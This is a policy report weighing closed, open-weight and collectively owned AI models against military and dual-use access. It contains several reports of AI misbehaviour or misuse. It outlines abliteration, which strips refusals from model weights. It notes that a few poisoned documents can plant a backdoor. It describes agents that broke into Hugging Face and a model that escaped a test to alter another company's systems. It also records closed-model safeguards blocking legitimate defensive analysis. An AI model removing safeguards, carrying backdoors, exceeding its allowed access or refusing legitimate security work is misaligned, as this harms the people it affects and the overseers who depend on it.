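# Open, Decentralised and Collective Ownership of AI Models: Effects on Military and Dual-Use Access

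## What ownership of an AI model means and how armies get access

Artificial intelligence (AI) models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude are files of numbers that, with suitable software and computer chips, turn an input such as a question or a photograph into an output. A few companies own most of the best-known models and sell access to them over the internet. Other developers publish their models for anyone to copy, and some projects try to train models on volunteers' computers or to put them under the joint control of members, citizens or states. Armed forces want these models for logistics, intelligence work and planning. The form of ownership affects which armies and private groups can use a model to cause harm, who could stop them, and how widely power over the technology is shared.

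### Weights, training and running a model

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of simple processing units joined by connections; a weight is the strength of one connection. During training, developers feed the model an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in its output. For a leading model, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and development costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers measure the effort as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

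All that money pays for a file that can fit on a pocket-sized drive. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on radiology images, for instance. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a skilled user who holds the weights can use it to undo that training. Safeguards are the measures that make a model or its host refuse, detect or block harmful requests. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so every copy of the model includes them until someone removes them. Input filters, account checks and monitoring run on the host's servers, so they don't cover a copy run elsewhere.

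Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Each answer takes far less computing power than training did, but the largest models still need powerful hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the risk of malicious use of the largest published models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because others lack the machines and expertise. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models, co-wrote the framework. Full control of a model therefore requires holding its file and, for the largest models, having the hardware and expertise to run it.

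### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed model is one whose weights stay with its developer or the developer's chosen hosts, so others can use it only as a service or under contract. Levels of access vary. Some customers get a chat window, while others get an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. A few developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights.

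An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. For example, the chip company Nvidia offers a compressed version of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, as Brookings mentions in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code, on terms that let anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose, though people often call open-weight models "open source" too. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models are not fully open source, because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and withholds the training code. The research collaboration BigScience released the weights, data and code for its model BLOOM, but under a use-based licence, which permits copying and forbids listed uses. Experts still disagree about whether such a licence is compatible with open source.

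Movement along this spectrum goes one way. A company can publish a closed model next year; nobody can close a published one.

### Four powers that usually travel together

Owning an AI model involves several powers, which different parties can hold. Four matter for military use: holding the model file, deciding who may use the model, seeing how they use it, and withdrawing it. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers has all four, since every request passes through those servers. It can refuse a customer, look for patterns of abuse and suspend an account the same day.

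An owner who publishes a model gives up most of this control at once. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in its 2024 report on published models that developers can no longer see or control what users do and cannot rescind access. Its example was the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Websites that host models can still delete a file. Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers but a weak one for determined people, who will find a copy or already have one.

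The powers can also separate when the model is not published. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, supplied the model for classified US military systems through the defence software firm Palantir. In April 2026 it told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch", Axios reports in *Anthropic* (2026). This claim served Anthropic's interests, because the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had labelled it a "supply chain risk", partly on the theory that it could tamper with military systems. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still upheld the label in September, finding it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the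 model and could in theory push updates to it. So a developer may be unable to see a deployed copy but still influence how it behaves, and a court may treat that influence as a form of control.

The table sets five arrangements against the four powers. Its entries describe the usual case, before anyone leaks or steals a file.

| Arrangement | Who holds the file | Who decides on users | Who sees the use | Who can withdraw it |
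|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed company model | The company and hosts it has chosen | The company, through contracts and terms of service | The company or host; on a customer's sealed network, only the customer | The company, by ending the service; hardly anyone but the customer on a sealed network |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads it | Each holder; a licence may forbid some uses | Each holder, and any cloud firm that rents out the machines, in part | Nobody, for copies already made |
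| Volunteer-trained and published model | Anyone who downloads it | The project until publication, each holder afterwards | As for an open-weight release | Nobody, for copies already made |
| Model held in pieces by a network | No participant alone; each has a part | The network, through its software rules or votes | Participants in part, depending on the design | Enough participants acting together, unless someone has assembled a full copy |
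| Model run by a public or international body | The body and its hosts | Its governing members, under their founding rules | The body, if it runs the service itself | The body, unless it has published the model or handed out copies |

Distributed training means training one model across several data centres under a single organisation. That organisation ends up with the whole model file, so the result can be an ordinary closed model. Decentralised training means training one model on hardware that many independent contributors supply over the internet. Collective ownership is separate from how a model is trained. It is an arrangement in which members, contributors, citizens or states jointly hold the right to decide how others use a model. When volunteers train a model together and then publish it, they give up that right, and from then on their model differs little from a company's open-weight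 release.

### How armed forces obtain a model

The most visible way armies get access to AI models is through a contract for a hosted service. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) documents these agreements using more than 400 pages of records that Biddle's outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The Pentagon says that about 1.3 million defence personnel had used GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, by May 2026.

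A large customer can also bargain over the product itself. Biddle found in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", though a request does not establish what OpenAI delivered. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI describes its later deal for classified work as cloud-only, with safety software that it runs and the involvement of its own security-cleared staff. Those terms would leave OpenAI some ability to monitor and stop the use of its models, though outsiders have to take much of its account on trust.

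A second route puts a working copy inside a classified network, where the supplier may have no connection to it. Claude was the only model on such systems until early 2026. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven more companies, soon joined by Oracle, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Financial Express, in *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*, identifies these networks as impact levels 6 and 7, which are among the department's most sensitive. Vincent (2026) explains in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary between military workspaces. Knowing that a model runs on a classified network is therefore not enough to determine how much its supplier can see.

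An army with its own servers can download an open-weight model without the supplier's consent and run it offline. The Pentagon still signed an agreement with Nvidia that centres on the company's open Nemotron models, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The most likely reason is that installing a model securely takes engineering help. Downloads leave little public trace, so this is probably the hardest access route to measure.

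A state can also try to compel a company by law. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make firms put government orders first, but it is less clear whether the act could force a developer to retrain a model. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) recounts how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February 2026 to allow "all lawful uses". The government then excluded Anthropic through the supply-chain label, which bars a firm from military work and also leaves the army without the firm's model.

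The last route is theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would get the weights without any of the safeguards that the host runs. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, is a cheaper but partial alternative. Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, so a developer can copy some of a closed model's ability without obtaining its weights.

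### Military access and dual-use access

Military access is the ability of armed forces or intelligence services to obtain and use a model. Dual-use access is the ability of any state or private actor to obtain a civilian model's capabilities that also serve weapons, cyberattack or surveillance. The two do not always increase together. If a company sells to one army and screens everybody else, that army gets extensive access while a criminal gang gets very little. An open-weight release widens access for every army and for the gang, within the limits of their hardware.

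How much this matters depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what the same actor could already do with other available tools. One more downloadable model may add almost nothing for a military with eight suppliers under contract, but it could add a lot for a militia that no supplier would serve. Bengio and colleagues caution, about the marginal-risk method as a whole, that small additions can also accumulate over successive releases.

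### A defence ministry and its surveillance reports

Suppose the defence ministry of a mid-sized country receives several thousand surveillance reports a day, including drone logs and intercepted calls, and has too few analysts to read them. It wants a model to summarise the reports and flag connections between them. US officials give a similar reason for their interest in such models.

If the ministry asks a company for access to its closed model, the company can refuse, or agree on condition that the ministry does not use the model to watch its own population. Somebody has to see the reports to check that condition, but few ministries would send secrets to a foreign company's servers. They will ask for a copy installed on their own servers, which leaves the company with a written promise and little means of checking whether the ministry keeps it.

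With an open-weight model, the ministry's engineers can download the file and fine-tune it on old reports paired with analysts' summaries without the developer knowing. A use-based licence might give the developer grounds to sue if it found out. The developer also could not easily have trained the model to lack this ability, because summarising a report on a tank column takes much the same skill as summarising an insurance claim. The same is true of a volunteer-trained model once its makers have published it, so the volunteers' real chance to object is before publication.

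If different people hold the pieces of a model, the ministry's reports would pass through strangers' computers, which probably rules the service out for secret material. The ministry's better option would be to gather enough pieces for a private copy, and whether the network could prevent that depends on its design. A public or international body would put the ministry's request to its members under whatever rules they have agreed. The ministry's own government may be one of those members, in which case it would vote on the request.

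### Four positions and five disagreements

Supporters of restricted access want the most capable models to stay with hosts that can screen users, watch for misuse and stop it, because a release cannot be undone. Supporters of open weights answer that publication lets outsiders inspect the technology, adapt it and use it for defence, and keeps a few companies and governments from controlling it. Other critics hold that free models mostly benefit armies and large companies, which already have the chips, data and engineers to exploit them. Advocates of collective ownership want contributors or the public to govern models jointly, with effective power to refuse uses they oppose.

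Their disagreements come down to five questions:

1. Can a model's owner actually refuse military use, and make the refusal stick?
2. How much capability do open weights add for armies and attackers, beyond what they can already get?
3. Can a scattered network of contributors train a powerful model?
4. Does wider access to models reduce the concentration of power?
5. Which legal controls still work once a model has no single holder?

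## The case for keeping the most capable models under restricted access

Most supporters of restricted access want to restrict only the most capable models and do not object to publishing small or ordinary ones. Their argument is that a developer loses control over a model once it puts the weights online.

### A decision nobody can reverse

When a software company fixes a dangerous fault in a program, most users install the fix because they want the program to work properly. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a published model can also release a safer version, but people who want that ability will keep the old file, which will work just as well in ten years.

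Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, write in *Beyond the Binary* that publishing a model has "no undo button". They add that developers may learn what a model can do only after publishing it, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that publishing is safe.

Suppose a developer can publish a model now or test it for another year. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *q* the chance that the extra year would reveal the danger, *H* the harm from publishing a dangerous model, and *B* the public benefit of having the model a year earlier. Waiting prevents *p* × *q* × *H* of harm on average but loses the public *B*. If *p* is 2% and *q* is 50%, waiting is the better choice when the harm would be more than 100 times the year's benefit. A model that could help someone make a pandemic virus might do that much harm,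 while one that writes advertising copy could hardly do so.

The argument is weakest on *H*, which should include only marginal risk. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model next month, waiting prevents at most a month of harm. Something like this happened in 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might give real help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that by July the Chinese company DeepSeek had an open-weight model that scored higher on general benchmarks, though those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk. One careful company can't achieve much, so most people who make this argument want standards that apply to every developer.

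### Safeguards and monitoring after release

A published model has usually been trained to refuse some requests, but removing those refusals takes few resources. One common method, abliteration, needs no retraining. An engineer runs the model on requests it refuses and requests it answers, finds the internal pattern that goes with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress it.

Peter Garraghan claims in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, one altered to remove its refusals. His company, Mindgard, sells AI security, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but the model-hosting site Hugging Face does list more than 8,000 models under that search term. HeadTopics' *UN Group Warns Governments on AI Radicalization Risk* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported organisation,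 found that people can now strip safeguards from the newest models within three days of release, compared with more than three weeks in 2024. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, since fine-tuning a model on harmless material sometimes makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

People trick closed models into giving dangerous answers too, but the developer of a closed model can act when it finds misuse. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered some customers had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those customers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer would have had no records to search and no accounts to close.

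The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, notes in *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. This complicates the argument for restricting access. Criminals may prefer closed models because they are stronger and don't require users to have their own hardware. But the companies that run closed models also search for abuse and publish what they find, while nobody does the same for models on private computers. The record therefore probably understates the misuse of open weights, though it's hard to tell by how much.

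Researchers are working on three kinds of safeguard: making models resist harmful fine-tuning, encrypting weights so that only authorised users can alter them, and making models "unlearn" selected dangerous knowledge before release. Özcan and colleagues regard all three as promising but at an early stage. If one of them survived a determined attack, the case for restricting access would lose much of its support, because people who downloaded the model still could not use it for the harm the safeguard was meant to prevent.

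### Access for every army and armed group at once

A company that publishes a model makes it available to every side in a conflict at once, including militias. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, November 2026), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines how open-source AI is spreading to malicious non-state actors and why policy responses have not kept up. A year earlier, UNIDIR had explained its reasons for studying the subject in *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025). It thought diplomats had too simple a picture of the spread of military AI, which they mostly imagined as autonomous weapons falling into the hands of terrorists. It planned one case study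 on armed groups that convert commercial drones and another on the malicious use of open-source language models, because the obstacles differ. Armed groups need parts and workshops for every drone they build, whereas a model costs almost nothing to copy and the obstacles to using it are computing power and skill.

These obstacles still keep most small groups from using the largest models, but they tend to shrink as hardware gets cheaper and developers fit more ability into smaller models. In autumn 2026, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told journalists that easier tools would let non-state actors carry out ever more sophisticated military operations, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. He gave no figures to support this forecast.

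The argument for restriction also becomes stronger as models improve. A weak model adds little to what armed groups can find in a library, but one that could plan and carry out a cyberattack on a power grid would add a great deal, and publishing it would make it available to all of them. Supporters of restriction therefore usually frame their argument in terms of capability thresholds, which lets them accept that nearly every open release to date has done more good than harm and still oppose the next one.

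### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the best-known person associated with this position, although he rejects its strictest version. On 24 July 2026, dozens of technology companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter supporting open weights, but Anthropic did not. Amodei published a reply three days later (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

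He wrote in the statement on Anthropic's website that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the models are open. The most dangerous model, he suggests, might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

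His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave in ways their makers did not intend. Open weights concern him here because guardrails are hard to apply to them, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. He thinks a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

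Amodei instead proposes that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and act against large-scale distillation. He also proposes that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, pass mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The tests would have to be worldwide, so China would have to agree to them. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them.

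Amodei disagrees most sharply with the companies' letter about whether AI favours attackers or defenders. The companies argued that broad access to AI helps defenders. Amodei answered, "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true." He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even with heavy government spending. Defenders have better prospects in software, where they can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it. The balance may well differ between fields, and Amodei wants tests to settle the question.

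If China can train a powerful model in secret, keeping American weights closed does not deny its army such a model. Restriction would most affect armed groups and countries with no leading developer of their own. A model's owner can still supply the armies it favours, as Anthropic has done by supplying Claude to the American military, so in practice restriction lets someone choose which armies get the best models.

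### Tiered release and structured access

The proposal to restrict access to the most capable models predates the 2026 dispute. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a September 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and co-authors, accepted that open-source development had mostly been good for software and AI, but argued that some models in the near future might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. The paper also looked for ways to gain the benefits of openness without publishing weights. For example, a developer can allow outside scrutiny by giving auditors and researchers special access to an unreleased model.

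In an approach now called structured access, the developer holds the weights and decides what each kind of user may do with the model. A member of the public who asks for working attack code gets a refusal, while a security researcher who has proved her identity and purpose may get an answer.

Tiered release applies the same thinking to the weights themselves. Tests of what a model can do determine how widely its developer may share it. Özcan and colleagues don't number their tiers or fix the thresholds between them, but they describe four levels of access:

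- **Open download.** Anyone may have the weights. They expect this to remain appropriate for most models.
- **Verified download.** A model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value goes only to researchers with checked credentials, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data.
- **Sandbox.** Researchers experiment with the model in a controlled environment and never receive the raw weights.
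- **No safe tier.** Some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025, shows how models might be sorted into open and restricted tiers. OpenAI delayed the release for further tests and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, to find out how dangerous the worst version would be. It concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available, and published it. That finding would place the model in the open tier. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI applied its own framework without outside oversight. They also call the comparison with existing models a moving target, since each release raises the level of danger against which the next is judged. Within weeks, DeepSeek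 and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

If the tests had gone badly, gpt-oss would have moved to verified download or a sandbox. With verified download, researchers can copy the weights, and a single leak makes a restricted release public. This happened to Meta's first Llama model in 2023, which spread over a file-sharing network about a week after Meta had offered it to approved researchers. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights never leave the host, but it is more expensive and lets the host see everyone's research.

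Özcan and colleagues would give government AI safety institutes the main role in setting the thresholds, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, though they admit that specialists disagree. In 2025 the US National Academies studied AI tools for designing proteins and found none able to produce a pandemic pathogen unaided. At around the same time, the RAND Corporation studied general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert level in biology. Both thought an attacker still needed considerable expertise, but a regulator could have taken RAND's warning as a reason to act and the National Academies' finding as a reason to keep watching.

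Tiers of this kind would probably restrict armed groups far more than armies, because a militia cannot pass a credentials check. A defence ministry's research laboratory might pass easily, at least in its own country, unless the rules excluded military work. Özcan and colleagues base their tiers on the risk of misuse and do not propose such an exclusion.

### The commercial objection

Companies that sell access to closed models have an obvious interest in persuading governments that open ones are dangerous. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reports the accusation that Anthropic wanted restrictions to protect its products. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* that the leaders of closed laboratories portray their open competitors as inherently risky. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's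 head of international business, gave these critics evidence when he said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", as quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*.

Amodei responds that he opposes barring American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, the ban that would help his company most. He concedes that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that this "has never been my goal". The tests he wants would also apply to Claude, and he speaks well of proposals that exempt less capable models developed by startups and universities.

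That is a fair reply to the charge of wanting a ban, but the conflict of interest remains. His other two measures would hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic, many of which publish their weights. Even a neutral test would probably restrict open models more. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability, its developer can add monitoring and account checks and still sell it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has no such remedy and may have to withhold it.

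Developers' commercial interest in restricting access does not make the argument for it wrong. UNIDIR and the Centre for Future Generations sell no models, and they share the worry that a release cannot be undone and that later use cannot be supervised. Commercial interest is a stronger objection to letting Anthropic, or any other developer, decide which models to restrict. An outside evaluator with access to both open and restricted models could reduce that problem if it did not depend on the companies for money or staff.

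## The case for publishing model weights

Any scheme that restricts access needs someone to decide who gets the best models. Supporters of open weights distrust anyone who would hold that power. They also make separate arguments about computer security, outside scrutiny, dependence on suppliers and competition with China, and a reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others.

### The industry letter of July 2026

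*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter that Anthropic did not sign, contains most of the arguments. More than 70 companies signed it at first, and a later version on Microsoft's website lists about 270 organisations.

The signatories want the US government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also ask it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and to act against unlawful copying of closed models without banning distillation in general. No signatory promises to publish a particular model.

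They concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Supporters of restriction would act before harm is demonstrated, because nobody can undo a release.

Many of the signatories make money when other people's models are free. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out machines that contain them, and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge customers for running open models. Palantir and Defense Unicorns supply software to armed forces. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also signed, and it has written that investors are putting billions of dollars into businesses with an open approach to AI. But OpenAI and Google signed too, although they mainly sell access to closed models, so this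 interest doesn't explain every signature.

### Who may use a model

A company that runs a closed model can refuse any customer, and a government that can pressure the company can use the same power. People who download a model and run it on their own machines need nobody's permission. *America Should Out-Open China*, by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, compares open models with the basic protocols of the internet, which spread because no ministry or company could choose who could build on them. The Cato Institute fears that top-down control would let a government interfere with people's access to information and services.

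This argument applies even if today's companies behave well, because their successors might not. Its supporters also have to accept that publishing a model's weights removes a company's power to cut off a militia as well as a dissident.

The argument is weaker for people who lack the computing power to run the models. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, whereas computers in the 1970s were getting smaller and more widely distributed. Someone who downloads a model too large for their own hardware still needs a cloud company to accept them as a customer.

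### Defenders and the Hugging Face attack

To test whether a hospital's network would withstand an AI-run attack, a security team has to simulate one. A closed model may refuse to help because the request resembles an attacker's.

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents later turned out to be OpenAI's. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help in analysing the attack. Hugging Face's staff completed the analysis with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers.

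The episode is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence for publishing model weights, because a developer could use structured access to relax the safeguards for security teams it had already checked. That would probably work for a company as well known as Hugging Face, but it might work less well for a small foreign hospital in the middle of an attack.

Withholding a model may also do less to keep its capabilities from attackers than its developer hopes. After Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public, the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, according to the blog Schneier on Security. Its author, the security expert Bruce Schneier, expects AI's growing ability to find software flaws to affect both attack and defence.

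### Inspection by outsiders

Customers of a closed model see only its answers. Researchers who have the weights can also study the calculations inside the model, test it without the developer watching, and keep a fixed copy so that the model doesn't change between tests. The letter's signatories compare this with open-source software, where outsiders find and repair faults.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025. According to the Manhattan Institute, it found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The evaluators also found the bias in downloaded copies, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have been the only cause.

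But weights are much harder to inspect than source code, because nobody can find a hidden instruction simply by reading a trillion numbers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute thinks it is difficult and perhaps impossible to verify that a downloaded model has no backdoor. Access to the training data would help, but many developers of open-weight models keep it private.

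### Dependence and foreign models

Most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to train a frontier model. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that they will build on open models and adapt them to local languages and laws. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it after a price rise or a diplomatic quarrel, though it will still depend on others for chips and newer models.

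Another argument for publishing weights, made in Just Security, is that users would turn to Chinese models if the United States stopped its companies from publishing theirs. Many already use them. Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. Downloads are a rough measure of influence, since many never lead to a product. Chinese developers also tend to attach fewer conditions. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters (roughly, weights), 81% of the Chinese releases carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of the American releases.

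This is a strong argument against restricting ordinary models in one country, because users can easily find a Chinese substitute. It is weaker when an American model has a dangerous ability that no open Chinese model has yet, because restricting the model would at least delay access to that ability. It is also a weak argument against Amodei's proposal for worldwide tests, if China agreed to them.

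### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sets out a broader theory about which technologies keep power spread out in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Fortune (2023) describes the piece as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

Buterin calls his view "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, especially those that work without a central authority. His examples include air filtering, open-source vaccines and secure phones.

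Buterin thinks that easy defence makes political freedom possible. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may end up ruling them. Switzerland could leave considerable power to its cantons partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Buterin therefore distrusts plans to make AI safe by giving "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single company, government or international body. The majority chose delay in all nine, though his respondents were not a representative sample of the public.

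He doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything. He doubts that a balance between many competing AIs would last, because a self-improving AI might pull ahead of the rest very quickly. Ethereum needed deliberate effort to reduce the share of its most common software from above 70% to under 45%, even without superintelligent competitors. He raised the idea of banning research on extremely advanced AI and requiring developers to open-source the models that remained legal.

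In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin criticised enthusiasts for decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. He called militaries the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and expected governments to exempt their own armies from safety rules. If stronger regulation proved necessary, he would favour controls on industrial AI chips. The chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, approved their use every week. Each approval would cover every chip at once, so it would be hard to exempt an army.

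In *Vitalik*, a translated essay on the balance of power, Buterin (2026) adds an economic argument for openness. If an organisation with twice its rival's resources makes more than twice the progress, a lead of 2 to 1 might become 2.02 to 1 after a year and keep growing. In the past, large organisations were often inefficient, and competitors could learn from their products by taking them apart. Automation now makes size less of a handicap, and proprietary software lets customers use a product without being able to inspect or change it, as is the case with closed AI models. Buterin suggests that governments force technology to spread, for example by taxing products according to how proprietary they are and exempting companies that share their technology.

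### Open models as a military advantage

Buterin is uneasy about military technology, but some supporters of open weights want their own country's armed forces to have easier access to AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made this argument in 2024, before the Pentagon signed its large agreements with AI developers. Its paper *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* warned that limits on open models could harm the defence industry.

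CSIS feared that the high cost of training models would let a few suppliers dominate, as happened after mergers in shipbuilding and aerospace. Open models could bring in more competitors, because a small contractor can adapt a model that someone else paid to train.

CSIS particularly emphasised maintenance. A model in a military system may need further training as conditions change, and a new contractor can't easily do that without the weights. The US Army had faced a similar problem with aircraft. When choosing a new assault aircraft, it rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winner's because the bidder had not fully met the Army's requirements for an open design. The winner gave the Army full access to the technical data needed for maintenance.

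An army can also run an open model on its own network without having to certify an outside developer, and can fine-tune it for work that commercial companies neglect. CSIS thought such models might help with flight control or with combining intelligence from several sources.

CSIS called its evidence preliminary and wanted the Pentagon to measure the effect on costs. The Pentagon's effort in 2026 to move classified work off Claude illustrates the danger of relying on one closed supplier. But by then the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies, so it had more ways to reduce that dependence than CSIS had considered.

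A rival army that downloads the weights gets the same benefits. Publication therefore helps one's own side most if its engineers use the model better than rivals do, or if rivals would have had an equally good model anyway. In principle, the Pentagon could avoid this problem by buying a private copy of the weights. CSIS thought closed developers were unlikely to let other contractors modify their weights, but a large enough customer might be able to insist on it.

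### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

American developers publish strong models irregularly, which makes it hard for other businesses to plan around them. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed a bargain that would give developers a reason to publish on a schedule.

The developers want legal protection when they cooperate. Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, and Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Lawfare suggests that they may have set this limit because they feared regulators.

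Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, Congress would protect developers that cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. Developers that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Many companies could then compete to host these American models, which should keep prices close to the cost of computing.

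Evaluation matters for open models too. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and Tech Policy Press argues that this is no reason to test it less rigorously.

A suitable model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal its developer's intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of such models may be narrow. That range could also shrink. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. As that gap closes, an American model will have to be closer to the frontier to win users from Chinese competitors, which may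 make it more likely to fail the risk evaluation. Developers could also decline the bargain and publish nothing.

*Position* (2025) instead proposes requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" models after a delay, each at most a small fraction of the frontier model's size. Researchers could use them to learn how larger models behave. These models would probably be safer to publish, but few businesses would choose one over a full-sized Chinese model.

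### What the case assumes about attack and defence

Whether publication makes people safer depends partly on how quickly attackers and defenders can each make use of a model.

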